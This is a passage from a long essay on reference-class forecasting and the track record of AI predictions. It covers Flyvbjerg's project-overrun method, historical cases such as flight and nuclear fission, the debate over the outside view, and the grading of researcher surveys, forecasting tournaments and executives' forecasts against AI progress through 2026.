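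The problem is smaller for someone who makes many predictions. Suppose one hospital model gives each of 500 patients a 30 percent chance of returning within 12 weeks, and another gives each of them 10 percent. If 150 patients return, the 10 percent figure was wrong for that group, and the model's makers can correct it. Roth and Tolbert argue that checking models where they disagree can remove most of the disagreement. But the arrival of AGI is a single case, and they argue that no such method works for single cases.

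### Where reference classes work well

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned Kahneman and Tversky's advice about the outside view into a routine method. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports that costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 45 percent for rail, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads. The forecasts had not become more accurate in 70 years. In 2004 the British government began requiring planners to correct for these underestimates.

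1. Find comparable past projects. Flyvbjerg used 172 completed roads.
2. Sort them by how far they went over budget. For 40 percent of the roads the overrun was at most 10 percent, and for 80 percent it was at most 32 percent.
3. Choose an acceptable risk and raise the estimate to match. A planner who wants an 80 percent chance of staying within budget adds 32 percent, so £100 million becomes £132 million.

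Past overruns already include the effects of problems that no planner foresaw, as the *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019) points out. Forecasters who use them therefore don't have to guess what will go wrong. This is attractive for AI, whose founders did not foresee that common sense would be harder than chess.

The first practical use was for a tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25 percent for contingencies and optimism, bringing the total to about £320 million. Reviewers who applied the rail figures estimated that a budget of £400 million would have an 80 percent chance of being enough. The tram that opened in 2014 combined parts of two planned lines and cost about £776 million. The change of route makes this an imperfect test, but the promoters had clearly been too hopeful.

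Planners often say that their project is unique. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) argues that rail lines can differ physically and still go over budget in much the same way, and that this statistical similarity is enough for prediction. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues asked the managers of 219 computing projects to rate from 1 to 10 how far they agreed that their project was unique and hard to compare with others. Each extra point was associated with about five percentage points more cost overrun. The researchers then looked for precedents for the 59 projects rated 7 or more, and for each they found one in the same organization or industry. One manager had given a 10 to his company's first installation of a standard warehouse program in the Czech Republic, although the company had already installed the program at nearly 1,000 sites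 elsewhere.

This is good evidence for premise 4, because AI developers who say that this time is different sound a lot like those managers. Part of the link between ratings and overruns could exist because managers whose projects are in trouble have a reason to call them unique. A bigger difficulty is that the researchers found precedents because other people had finished similar projects. For example, California has never built a high-speed railway, but dozens exist elsewhere. AGI had no such precedent, because nobody had finished one anywhere during the fifty years in question.

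Flyvbjerg thinks the outside view helps most with projects that are new to their planners but use well-known technology. He admits that a good reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technology, and that the outside view can miss unprecedented outcomes. *Should we build more large dams?* (2014) reports a similar doubt from two critics, who think the method may misjudge the risks of rare megaprojects unlike any built before.

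### How the AI record compares

The table sets the record of AI beside the conditions that make the method work for roads.

| Condition | Roads | AI projects before the mid-2000s |
|---|---|---|
| Many completed cases | 172 | Nine well-known efforts, and no completed AGI |
| Similar causes | Planners underestimate costs in similar ways | Mixed: exponential search, missing common sense, cheaper rival computers |
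| Recorded outcomes | A budget and a final cost | Good for translation and speech, unpublished for British AI, disputed for the perceptron |
| Fair selection | Comparable roads with usable data | Mostly efforts that people remember as disappointments |

With so few cases, any base rate is sensitive to which ones are included. None of the nine efforts produced AGI, so Laplace's rule of succession would give the next one a chance of 1 in 11. If the class includes only GPS and Cyc, which clearly aimed at general AI, the chance becomes 1 in 4. If it includes 1,000 AI projects of every kind, the chance falls to 1 in 1,002. These estimates differ only because the classes contain different numbers of projects, none of which produced AGI.

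Developers usually reply that their methods are new. Flyvbjerg's road and rail figures are a reason for caution, because engineers' tools changed a great deal over 70 years and their cost forecasts did not improve. A new method makes the old projects a poor comparison only if the old method caused their failures. That was true of GPS and Cyc, whose builders wrote the intelligence by hand. But overconfidence comes from the people making the plans, and learning from data instead of writing rules does not remove it. So premise 4 is fairly convincing as a claim about developers' promises and much weaker as a claim about what machines can do.

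### What other classes suggest

Several other classes are at least as natural as earlier AI projects, and they give very different answers.

| Class | Its record | What it suggests for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier AI projects | Many missed goals, no AGI | Any one project will probably fall short |
| Large engineering programs | Most finish late or over budget | It will cost more than planned |
| Long-sought technologies that arrived | A median of 75 years in Davidson's 11 examples | About an even chance by 2031, judged from 1956 |
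| Long-sought technologies that have not | No successes, by definition | No date at all |
| Open mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 solved each year | About a 6 percent chance in any ten years |

Engineering programs have the best data, but Flyvbjerg's classes contain only completed projects, so they cannot show how often a project never finishes. An optimist could compare AGI with wartime and national crash programs. The Manhattan Project tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, about three years after it began, and Apollo met the deadline President Kennedy set in 1961 for landing on the moon. Apollo's engineers already understood the physics, so their work was mostly what Armstrong and colleagues call grind. Whether the same is true of AGI is one of the main points in dispute.

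Sorting technologies by whether they were eventually built doesn't help a forecaster choose what to compare an unbuilt technology with. George Cayley sketched an aircraft with fixed wings and a separate means of propulsion in 1799, but nobody could build a working powered aircraft until 1903. A forecaster in 1902 could not have known whether to group powered flight with the successes or the failures without already knowing the outcome. The two groups together would make a sound base for a forecast, but nobody has a full list of everything that inventors wanted to build but could not.

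Commercial fusion is the usual example of a technology that is always said to be a few decades away. In January 1958 the British physicist John Cockcroft announced that a machine called ZETA had probably produced controlled fusion, and he thought commercial power was about twenty years off. He had to withdraw the fusion claim within months. In December 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had put into it, but the lasers had drawn about 100 times as much energy from the grid as the pellet released. Fusion researchers correctly believed that controlled fusion was possible, but they underestimated by decades how long it would take to produce commercial electricity.

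Alchemy is a stranger comparison, though Dreyfus put it in the title of his 1965 report. Alchemists tried for more than a thousand years to turn other metals into gold, and failed because chemical reactions cannot change one element into another. Ernest Rutherford reported the first artificial change of one element into another in 1919, using a nuclear reaction, and physicists used nuclear reactions to make radioactive gold from mercury in 1941, at great expense. Alchemy is therefore a good precedent for pursuing an achievable goal with a method that could never have worked.

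Mathematical conjectures have a clear base rate. If 1 in 170 is resolved each year, half remain open after about 118 years. But each conjecture has an exact statement, and everyone can agree when somebody has proved it, while people still argue over what would count as AGI. Money and faster computers have also helped AI much more than they usually helped mathematicians.

### Flight and fission

The history of early flight is often cited as a warning against confident pessimism. In 1901 the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that a flying machine able to carry even one man would require some new metal or some new force. On October 7, 1903, an aircraft designed by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River at launch. The War Department had given him $50,000 to build it. Two days later the New York Times suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might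 produce a machine that really flew in "from one million to ten million years", reasoning from the time that evolution needs to make a wing. Langley's aircraft crashed again on December 8. Nine days later, Wilbur and Orville Wright made four flights near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, the last of which lasted 59 seconds.

Wilbur Wright admitted in a 1908 speech that he had told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. By the end of 1902, however, the brothers had measured wing shapes in a wind tunnel, made hundreds of glides, and learned to steer in the air. Anyone who knew this could have made a better forecast than someone who counted crashes. Langley's failures, though informative about his own aircraft, gave almost no evidence about the Wrights'.

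The other story concerns Rutherford, by then the most respected nuclear physicist in Britain. On September 11, 1933, he told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about it in The Times. According to Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, the remark annoyed Szilard, and he thought about it as he walked. While crossing a street, he realized that if a neutron split an atom and released two more neutrons, those could split further atoms, and the reaction would grow by itself.

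Szilard had an idea but no element that would make it work, though some people retell the story as a refutation within 24 hours. He applied for a patent in 1934 and spent years considering the wrong elements. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence that uranium splits. The first controlled chain reaction took place in Chicago on December 2, 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech. Rutherford had been talking mainly about firing protons at atoms, and he was right that this wastes far more energy than it yields, but he wrongly extended the conclusion to every other way of getting energy from atoms.

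A careful forecaster in 1903 could have found the evidence for flight, though few people had seen it. In 1933 nobody knew that uranium would split, so studying physicists' plans would not have revealed it. If AGI needs one more idea of that kind, neither a base rate nor a close look at today's laboratories will let forecasters predict when it will come.

Neither story shows how often confident pessimists are wrong. People retell them because the reversals were so quick, while nobody collects anecdotes about the many experts who correctly dismissed perpetual motion machines. Similarly, a list of failed AI projects doesn't show how often confident optimists are wrong, because it leaves out the successes. Cockcroft is a useful third case because he had been Rutherford's colleague, and his own proton experiments were among the results Rutherford was discussing in 1933. He later made the opposite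 mistake and was far too optimistic about nuclear power.

### The dispute over the outside view

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, uses the term *reference class tennis* for arguments in which each side offers its favorite comparison and uses it to end the discussion. In his description, the case in question differs from the members of each side's class more than those members differ from one another. He had in mind a 2012 argument with Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to resemble Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. Yudkowsky answered that such an AI would differ far more from Google Maps than Google Maps does from other advice software.

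His test of similarity is sensible, but the nine AI efforts differ so much that it is easy to pass. They include an early puzzle solver (GPS), a network for recognizing shapes, and a market in specialized computers (Lisp machines). A modern language model may be no more different from GPS than GPS is from a Lisp machine, and if so, it passes. Adding more dissimilar members would make the test even easier to pass and the class less useful, so a good class also needs members that resemble each other.

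The economist Robin Hanson is the best-known defender of the outside view in this debate. He prefers to reason from regularities that have held in other settings, because a theory invented for one unprecedented event can't be checked against earlier cases. He once asked AI researchers he met how far their own subfield had come toward human-level ability over the previous twenty years. A typical answer was 5 to 10 percent, and at that pace covering the full distance would take 200 to 400 years.

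Even Hanson has used this method to make a forecast that was not cautious. In 2008 he compared the arrival of advanced AI with the arrival of farming and of industry. By his rough estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years with farming, and every 15 years with industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. So he expected a long wait and then extraordinarily fast growth. Two past jumps are very few to generalize from, and it is hard to check whether AI would cause a third.

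In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, proposed that people stop saying "outside view" and name the method they were using instead. He had heard people apply the term to extending a trend, trusting experts, averaging several models, correcting for a known bias, and distrusting anything that sounded weird. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The experiments that made the outside view respectable had tested reference classes, so he thought the other practices did not deserve the same respect.

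The argument from past failure can be a bias correction or a reference class forecast, and it is useful to ask which is meant. Someone who says "AI was over-hyped before, so today's dates are probably too early" is correcting for a bias by an amount they choose. To make a reference class forecast, they would have to list the past promises, check how each turned out, and work out the typical error. Kokotajlo likes reference classes and objects only to the label "outside view".

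In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky argued that in all the successful experiments the new case was of the same kind as the old ones, as when people use how late they bought Christmas presents in earlier years to predict how late they will buy them this year. Another reader replied that even this takes judgment, because next year is never quite like the last ten, and so AI differs from Christmas shopping in degree, which is true, although the difference is very large.

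Ben Garfinkel, who studied AI governance at Oxford, defended the use of reference classes on different grounds. He thought people reason so badly about complicated events that even a mediocre reference class can improve on the argument it replaces. He also pointed out that contestants in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments could choose among many classes for any political question, and the good forecasters still chose well. But most of Tetlock's questions were resolved within about a year, which gave contestants feedback that AGI forecasters lack. Garfinkel suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", because there is always more than one.

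Garfinkel's best example was a claim that AI had just reached the intelligence of an insect at about the time computers reached the power of an insect's brain. If so, human-level AI might arrive as soon as computers matched the power of a human brain. Garfinkel remembered that Hans Moravec had called the machines of the 1980s insectlike, and that in 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had described the machines of the 1970s in almost the same way. He distrusted the impression because able people had formed it about very different machines. A reply suggested that Bostrom's remark was little more than a quip, and that newer claims rested on some attempt to compare programs with real bees. Garfinkel agreed that careful comparisons of this kind would make the older cases matter less.

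That exchange is a good model for the argument from past failure. A loose reference class gave a reason to ask for better evidence, which could then outweigh it. A loose class can't do much more than that, and sometimes it misleads. Garfinkel's own counterexample was early 2020, when many people may have taken COVID-19 too lightly because they compared it with earlier disease scares.

Later readers of *Taboo “Outside View”* also defended the term. One pointed out that people misuse "entropy" and "capitalism" too, yet nobody proposes dropping those words. Another still found it helpful to distinguish arguments based on patterns, which this reader called outside views, from arguments about mechanisms, but agreed that the label had made Hanson's comparison with farming and industry seem stronger than it was.

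### What makes one class better than another

A forecaster should decide what belongs in a class before looking at how its members turned out. The nine AI efforts fail this test, and so do lists of refuted skeptics. A class made up of every AI program that DARPA funded between 1963 and 1993 would pass, because membership doesn't depend on whether a program succeeded or failed.

The past cases should also share the cause the forecaster expects to matter in the new case. For example, a forecaster who doubts a company's promised release date should compare it with earlier promises by companies under similar pressure to attract money. The Lisp machine market collapsed because ordinary computers got better, so its collapse is weak evidence about whether neural networks will stop improving.

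If a reference class has enough members, a researcher can test how well it predicts them. For example, a researcher can predict one road's overrun from the other 171, compare the prediction with the actual overrun, and repeat this for every road. If the errors are smaller than those from a class of all construction projects, the narrower class is better for roads. Nine mixed AI projects are too few for this test. The list of expected inventions that Davidson suggested would allow it. That makes the list the most promising class here for AGI, but somebody would have to compile it first.

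Several classes may remain, and choosing among them takes judgment. *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference* (2007) makes this point about evidence in court, but argues that the need for judgment doesn't rule out formal analysis. A forecaster can calculate an answer from each reasonable class and report the range. If the range is wide, as it is for AGI, a figure from one class gives a false impression of precision.

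Projects that are a poor match for AGI can also provide a lower limit for its overruns. In 2004 a Swedish official needed to estimate the cost of dismantling the country's nuclear power plants, which no country had yet done on that scale. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, the official proposed using the overruns of roads, bridges, tunnels and railways as a minimum, assuming that nuclear work would be riskier. The industry could start paying into a fund at once, and the government could raise the payments as it learned more. The same reasoning applies when a developer announces a budget and a date for AGI. Building AGI is surely harder to plan than an ordinary computing project, for which British guidance adds between 10 and 200 percent to the budget. An outsider can reasonably add at least the usual overrun for computing projects to the developer's plan, without deciding whether AGI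 is more like flight or fusion.

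## Projects and forecasts since 2006

The case for discounting AI promises is based on the first fifty years, so it can be tested only on the years since 2006. Suppose a forecaster had decided in 2006 to double every announced AI timeline, so that "five years" became ten. Doubling is arbitrary, but it is a mild correction for the planning fallacy. Kahneman's textbook, for example, took about four times as long as his team expected.

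### Brains, hospitals and cars

In a 2009 talk, the neuroscientist Henry Markram said his group would reverse-engineer the human brain within a decade by simulating its 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer. The European Union promised his Human Brain Project $1.3 billion. Hundreds of neuroscientists protested against its management in 2014, and Markram lost control of it the next year. Others kept the project going until 2023 and produced brain atlases and shared computing tools, so Funk and Smith overstate its failure when they write in The Wire Science that it crashed in 2015. But nobody produced the simulation Markram had promised. A detailed simulation that his laboratory published in 2015 covered about 31,000 rat neurons, or one for every 2.8 million in a human brain.

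Work on simulating a much smaller animal suggests how far off the goal was. In an essay on mistaken predictions, Brooks (2017) pointed out that biologists had known the complete wiring of a worm with 302 neurons for about thirty years, but a project to simulate it was still less than half finished.

IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM then sold it to hospitals as an adviser to doctors. The consulting firm McKinsey predicted that such systems would make nurses 30 to 50 percent more productive. A Texas cancer center spent about $62 million on a Watson project before shelving it. In 2019 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* concluded that Watson had "overpromised and underdelivered". IBM sold much of its health business in 2022.

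Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a Toronto audience in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it obvious that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Hospitals still want radiologists, and the Mayo Clinic had about 55 percent more of them in 2025 than in 2016. Hinton has since said that he was talking only about reading images and was wrong about the timing. Programs match specialists at reading some kinds of scans, but radiologists also carry out procedures and advise other doctors.

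Hinton's forecast is one of four misses in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The others are that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The one correct forecast was that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which a Google system did in 2025. One in five is a poor record, but the site picks the most prominent predictions it can find, so this is not a base rate for AI forecasts, just as the nine famous disappointments were not a base rate for AI projects.

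Car and technology executives did worse. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, lists 20 of their forecasts about self-driving cars, which he collected in 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, some of them seven years earlier, and by his reckoning none had come true. Doubling the time the executives allowed would not have been enough, since a forecast made in 2017 for 2021 would have moved to 2025 and still failed.

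Funk and Smith's essay also shows the risk of dismissing every claim of progress in AI. In 2021 they quoted a structural biologist who called the claim that Google DeepMind had solved protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, "laughable". The biologist objected partly because the company had not shared its code. DeepMind released the code that July, biologists around the world began using the program, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

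### Rodney Brooks's predictions

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who answered Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", is the best-documented skeptic of these years. His 2017 essay starts from the futurist Roy Amara's saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Brooks thought people had overestimated AI in the 1960s and the 1980s and were doing it again. He also thought they judged machines as they judge each other. Someone who describes a photograph well can usually answer questions about it, so people assume that a program with the same skill has the same understanding.

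He believed AGI was possible in principle but much further away than most commentators said, and he wondered whether humans were clever enough to build it. As evidence of the distance, he wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. That stopped being true in less than ten years, and by the end of 2025 the best model could fix about 81 percent of the real software faults in a standard test.

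On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. Most have the form "no earlier than" a given year. In January 2026 he judged that they had held up pretty well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic. For example, he had predicted that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of American sales before 2027, and in 2025 they were below 8.5 percent. He had also expected the next big thing in AI to emerge between 2023 and 2027 from ideas already in print. Language models fit that description, since the paper behind them was published in June 2017. He admits he had no idea what the next big thing would be.

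Brooks most recently graded his predictions in the summer of 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He settled seven more of them early, six in his own favor. One of the six was that robots able to help old people wash, use the toilet and get out of bed would not be on sale before 2028. He has not yet seen a reliable demonstration of any of those tasks. He admits that he was too optimistic in expecting companies to fly tourists to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026. Nineteen predictions remain open, including five for events he does not expect before 2050.

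Brooks keeps an honest record of his predictions, which few forecasters do, but "no earlier than" predictions are easy to get right because only an event that comes too soon can refute them. Someone who had predicted "no earlier than 2100" for every item on his list would have scored at least as well as Brooks while giving readers less information.

The grading also depends on definitions. Brooks had predicted that no driverless taxi service would pick people up and drop them off anywhere they liked in a major American city before 2032. By the start of 2025, Waymo, a sister company of Google, ran a service in San Francisco that by his own account looked and felt like that. He files it under "hemming and hawing" and does not count it against himself, because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck. His objection has some force. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered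 more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, and so many sent confirmation requests to staff at once that they blocked intersections. Still, a more hopeful forecaster would have given a better answer to someone who wanted to know in 2018 when they could ride across the city with nobody in the driver's seat.

### The survey of 352 researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace asked researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. About 21 percent, or 352 people, replied. She worded the question in several ways, such as asking for the year by which a milestone had a 50 percent chance of being reached, or the chance of reaching it by 2026. In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander graded the answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* by comparing the median year given for a 50 percent chance with his best estimate of the year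 AI reached the milestone.

Eleven of the 32 dates had come due by 2023, and AI had reached 11 milestones, so in total the researchers were exactly right. But only five milestones were on both lists. The six overdue ones were beating the best players of StarCraft and of Angry Birds, learning Atari games quickly, folding laundry, telephone banking, and translating as well as a fluent amateur. The six that came early, all with a median date of 2026, were these:

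- transcribing speech in many accents
- writing simple programs in the language Python
- answering open-ended factual questions
- answering questions that have no definite answer
- explaining a program's moves in a game
- reconstructing a scene in three dimensions from video

Researchers had been too hopeful about games and robots and too cautious about language, and the two errors canceled out. A forecaster who doubled each of the researchers' predicted waits would have expected AI to reach only one of the 32 milestones by 2023, winning at poker, and would have missed the ten others it reached.

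The longest-range forecasts have proved the least accurate since Alexander graded them. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics contest, in 2051, and to prove theorems fit for the best mathematical journals in 2066. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warns that the unchecked ones may contain errors, but if even a few belong in a top journal, the forecast for journal-quality theorems was 40 years too late.

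Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and 740 respondents, most of them new. Their forecasts were much less accurate. Nine of the milestones had been reached by 2023, all before the new median dates, and respondents had given eight of them less than a 10 percent chance of being reached so soon. Some had already been reached before the survey. A program called Pluribus had beaten leading professionals at poker in 2019, yet the median answer for that milestone was 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and, according to Alexander's judges, reached five milestones that respondents had expected to take four to ten years.

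AI researchers are unlikely to have become worse at forecasting while their field advanced. Alexander suspects that many of them, whatever the year, answer with a length of time that sounds right, such as six years for something hard but not impossible. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later. This habit happened to produce roughly accurate forecasts in 2016, but by 2022 it produced dates that were far too late.

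### Forecasters in competition

AI researchers have little practice at forecasting, so tournaments with practiced forecasters are a stronger test. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned questions on AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, and offered prize money. The questions covered developments from six months to more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers, and Prieto (2023) checked the forecasts on those questions for bias in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*.

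He checked where each true value fell within the range that Metaculus had predicted. If forecasts are unbiased, a tenth of the results should land in the lowest tenth of the predicted ranges, another tenth in the next, and so on. Across all the questions, the results were spread about that evenly, but they differed by type of question. AI did better on benchmarks (standard tests of what a system can do) than the forecasters had expected. They had overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and perhaps slightly in economic measures.

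A 2021 analysis of 64 Metaculus questions found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did. Prieto's split by type may explain why such a pooled result was hard to interpret. He doubts how informative some of his own questions are, though. One series tracked the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends on conference deadlines.

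The forecasts were also not very good. Prieto compared each one with a baseline that treated every value in the range as equally likely, and scored it by how much more probability it had put near the true value. A score of zero means the forecast did no better than the baseline. The average score was 0.7, against about 2.2 for comparable questions across the site, and roughly 30 percent of the forecasts scored below zero.

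Forecasters in other contests also underestimated progress on benchmarks. According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt held a contest in mid-2021 with skilled forecasters on a site called Hypermind. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, on which the best model had scored about 7 percent when the benchmark was released. The forecasters expected a score of 13 percent by June 2022 and thought anything above 20 percent very unlikely. The best model's score by then was 50 percent. Steinhardt's own guess had been lower than the forecasters'.

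In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked 169 people similar questions. About half were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, and the rest were experts on AI and other risks. By mid-2025, 38 questions had been settled, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated the pace of AI progress. The experts had given chances of 21, 25 and 44 percent that models would reach the scores they did on three benchmarks, and the superforecasters had given lower chances. Both groups also expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost between $100 million and $180 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million.

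The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them to predict the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

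A reader of that post pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of only 15 problems on the test. Earlier models had solved just one each, but together they had solved three different problems. Luck alone can easily move a score by 12 points on a test this small. The conclusion is still probably right, because experts have now been wrong in the same direction on several benchmarks, but this example is weaker evidence for it than a jump to the 2030 figure suggests.

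One of the panel's longer-term forecasts may also be fulfilled early. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gives a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI made a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of those problems. If mathematicians accept it as a solution, it will have come 14 years before the panel's deadline.

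Forecasting itself has turned out to be another example. In early 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the top human forecasters on a test called ForecastBench by 2028, although according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the published summary gives a misleading impression of the full results. By July an analysis found AI level with superforecasters. On September 5 an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In the newest comparison, from December, Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters were ahead of the ten best AI forecasters by a margin far too small to distinguish from chance.

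### Forecasts for 2025 and after

Forecasters seem to have learned from these surprises, at least on benchmarks. In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people answered a survey about the coming year, and Epoch AI compared their median answers with what happened. Most had heard of the survey through a newsletter and social media posts about AI. Half of the respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group expected much faster progress than the researchers of 2016 had.

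The table adds a column for a forecaster who expected only half the predicted change, which over a single year is roughly equivalent to doubling the wait. Where a new OpenAI model raised a starting score during the survey, the table uses the higher score.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Start | Median forecast | Half the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 0.86 | 1.13 |
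| SWE-bench Verified, real software faults | 72% | 88% | 80% | 81% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 49% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 25% | 60% | 42% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 32% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $10 billion | $30 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

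The discount would have improved the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and public concern and made the other five worse. Its success on SWE-bench Verified may be misleading, because the forecasters may have misjudged the quality of the test more than the ability of the models. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that at least 59 percent of the 138 problems it had checked in SWE-bench Verified had faulty tests that reject correct answers. That is about 82 of the set's 500 problems, so a model that solved every problem correctly could have scored no more than about 84 percent unless its answers happened to match what the faulty tests required.

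The revenue forecast has the largest error in the table. The starting figure was a few months old, and Epoch AI estimates that the true one was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents extrapolated growth of two or three times a year, which would have given at most $19 billion even from the right starting point, but revenue actually grew nearly fivefold.

Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses human abilities. When the group later graded its predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had run at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, models score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but actual models had not reached that score by the end of the year. At two-thirds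 of the pace, everything takes 50 percent longer than predicted, so doubling the waits in "AI 2027" would have overcorrected somewhat, though it would have been much more accurate than doubling any of the waits in the surveys.

The same holds in a grading that covers more of 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with progress over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts less so, and that his own forecasts of March 2025 were also too slow. Those who had been too optimistic were mostly the leaders of AI companies, and only slightly. If they said that something would happen in six months, a good guess was six to 18 months, a range whose midpoint is twice their estimate.

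Discounting forecasts for optimism still works for people who are selling or promoting something, but not for surveys. This would be expected if the old failures mostly reflected people's overconfidence in their own plans. If they had mostly reflected the difficulty of the problem, survey respondents should have been too optimistic as well.

Dylan Matthews, a former journalist, draws a bolder lesson in *The AI people have been right a lot*. In 2015 he had dismissed worries about powerful AI, partly because only a small community held them and mainstream institutions seemed unconcerned. He now trusts that community much more. Two members he names, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, came third and fourteenth among the 421 forecasters for 2025. But it is easy to pick out a group as good forecasters after its members have been right. In the same survey, people who expected human-level machines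 by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later.

### Benchmarks, deployment and general AI

Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks until about 2024 and have been roughly right since, except for some panels that still underestimate it. Nearly all promises about machines in the physical world have fallen behind schedule. Brooks offers an explanation in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026). He writes that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to mature, after which improvements can arrive every six months, and hype spreads even faster. Getting a product into wide use typically takes another twenty years or more, even for software, and reshaping the economy takes over fifty. People who watch the six-monthly improvements expect everything else to move as quickly.

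His account fits self-driving cars well. In 1987 he first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway, and in 2012 he first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars. By August 2026 Waymo had a license for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a small share of the city's traffic. A self-driving car company with better benchmark scores still has to build vehicles, satisfy regulators, and hire people to clean and rescue the cars.

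The revenue figures fit less well. Three companies that sell mostly software and access to it increased their revenue almost fivefold in a year, which even enthusiasts had not expected. When a reader suggested that these cycles might be getting shorter, Brooks replied that people always think "this time is different". That warning is fair, but it doesn't answer the reader's point, because a language model reaches new customers through phones or computers they already own. A better reply would be that revenue can grow quickly from a small base long before most firms change how they work. It is too early to check Brooks's estimate that reshaping the economy will take fifty years.

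Forecasts of general AI are hard to grade before the event happens, but they can be checked for consistency, and they are inconsistent. In a 2016 survey, Grace asked when unaided machines would do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the median answer was 45 years away. She also asked when machines could do every human occupation better and more cheaply, which is nearly the same thing, and the median was 122 years. On Metaculus, the forecast date for an easier version of general AI moved from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3 came out, gradually moved about 15 years later for no clear reason, and moved earlier again in April 2022.

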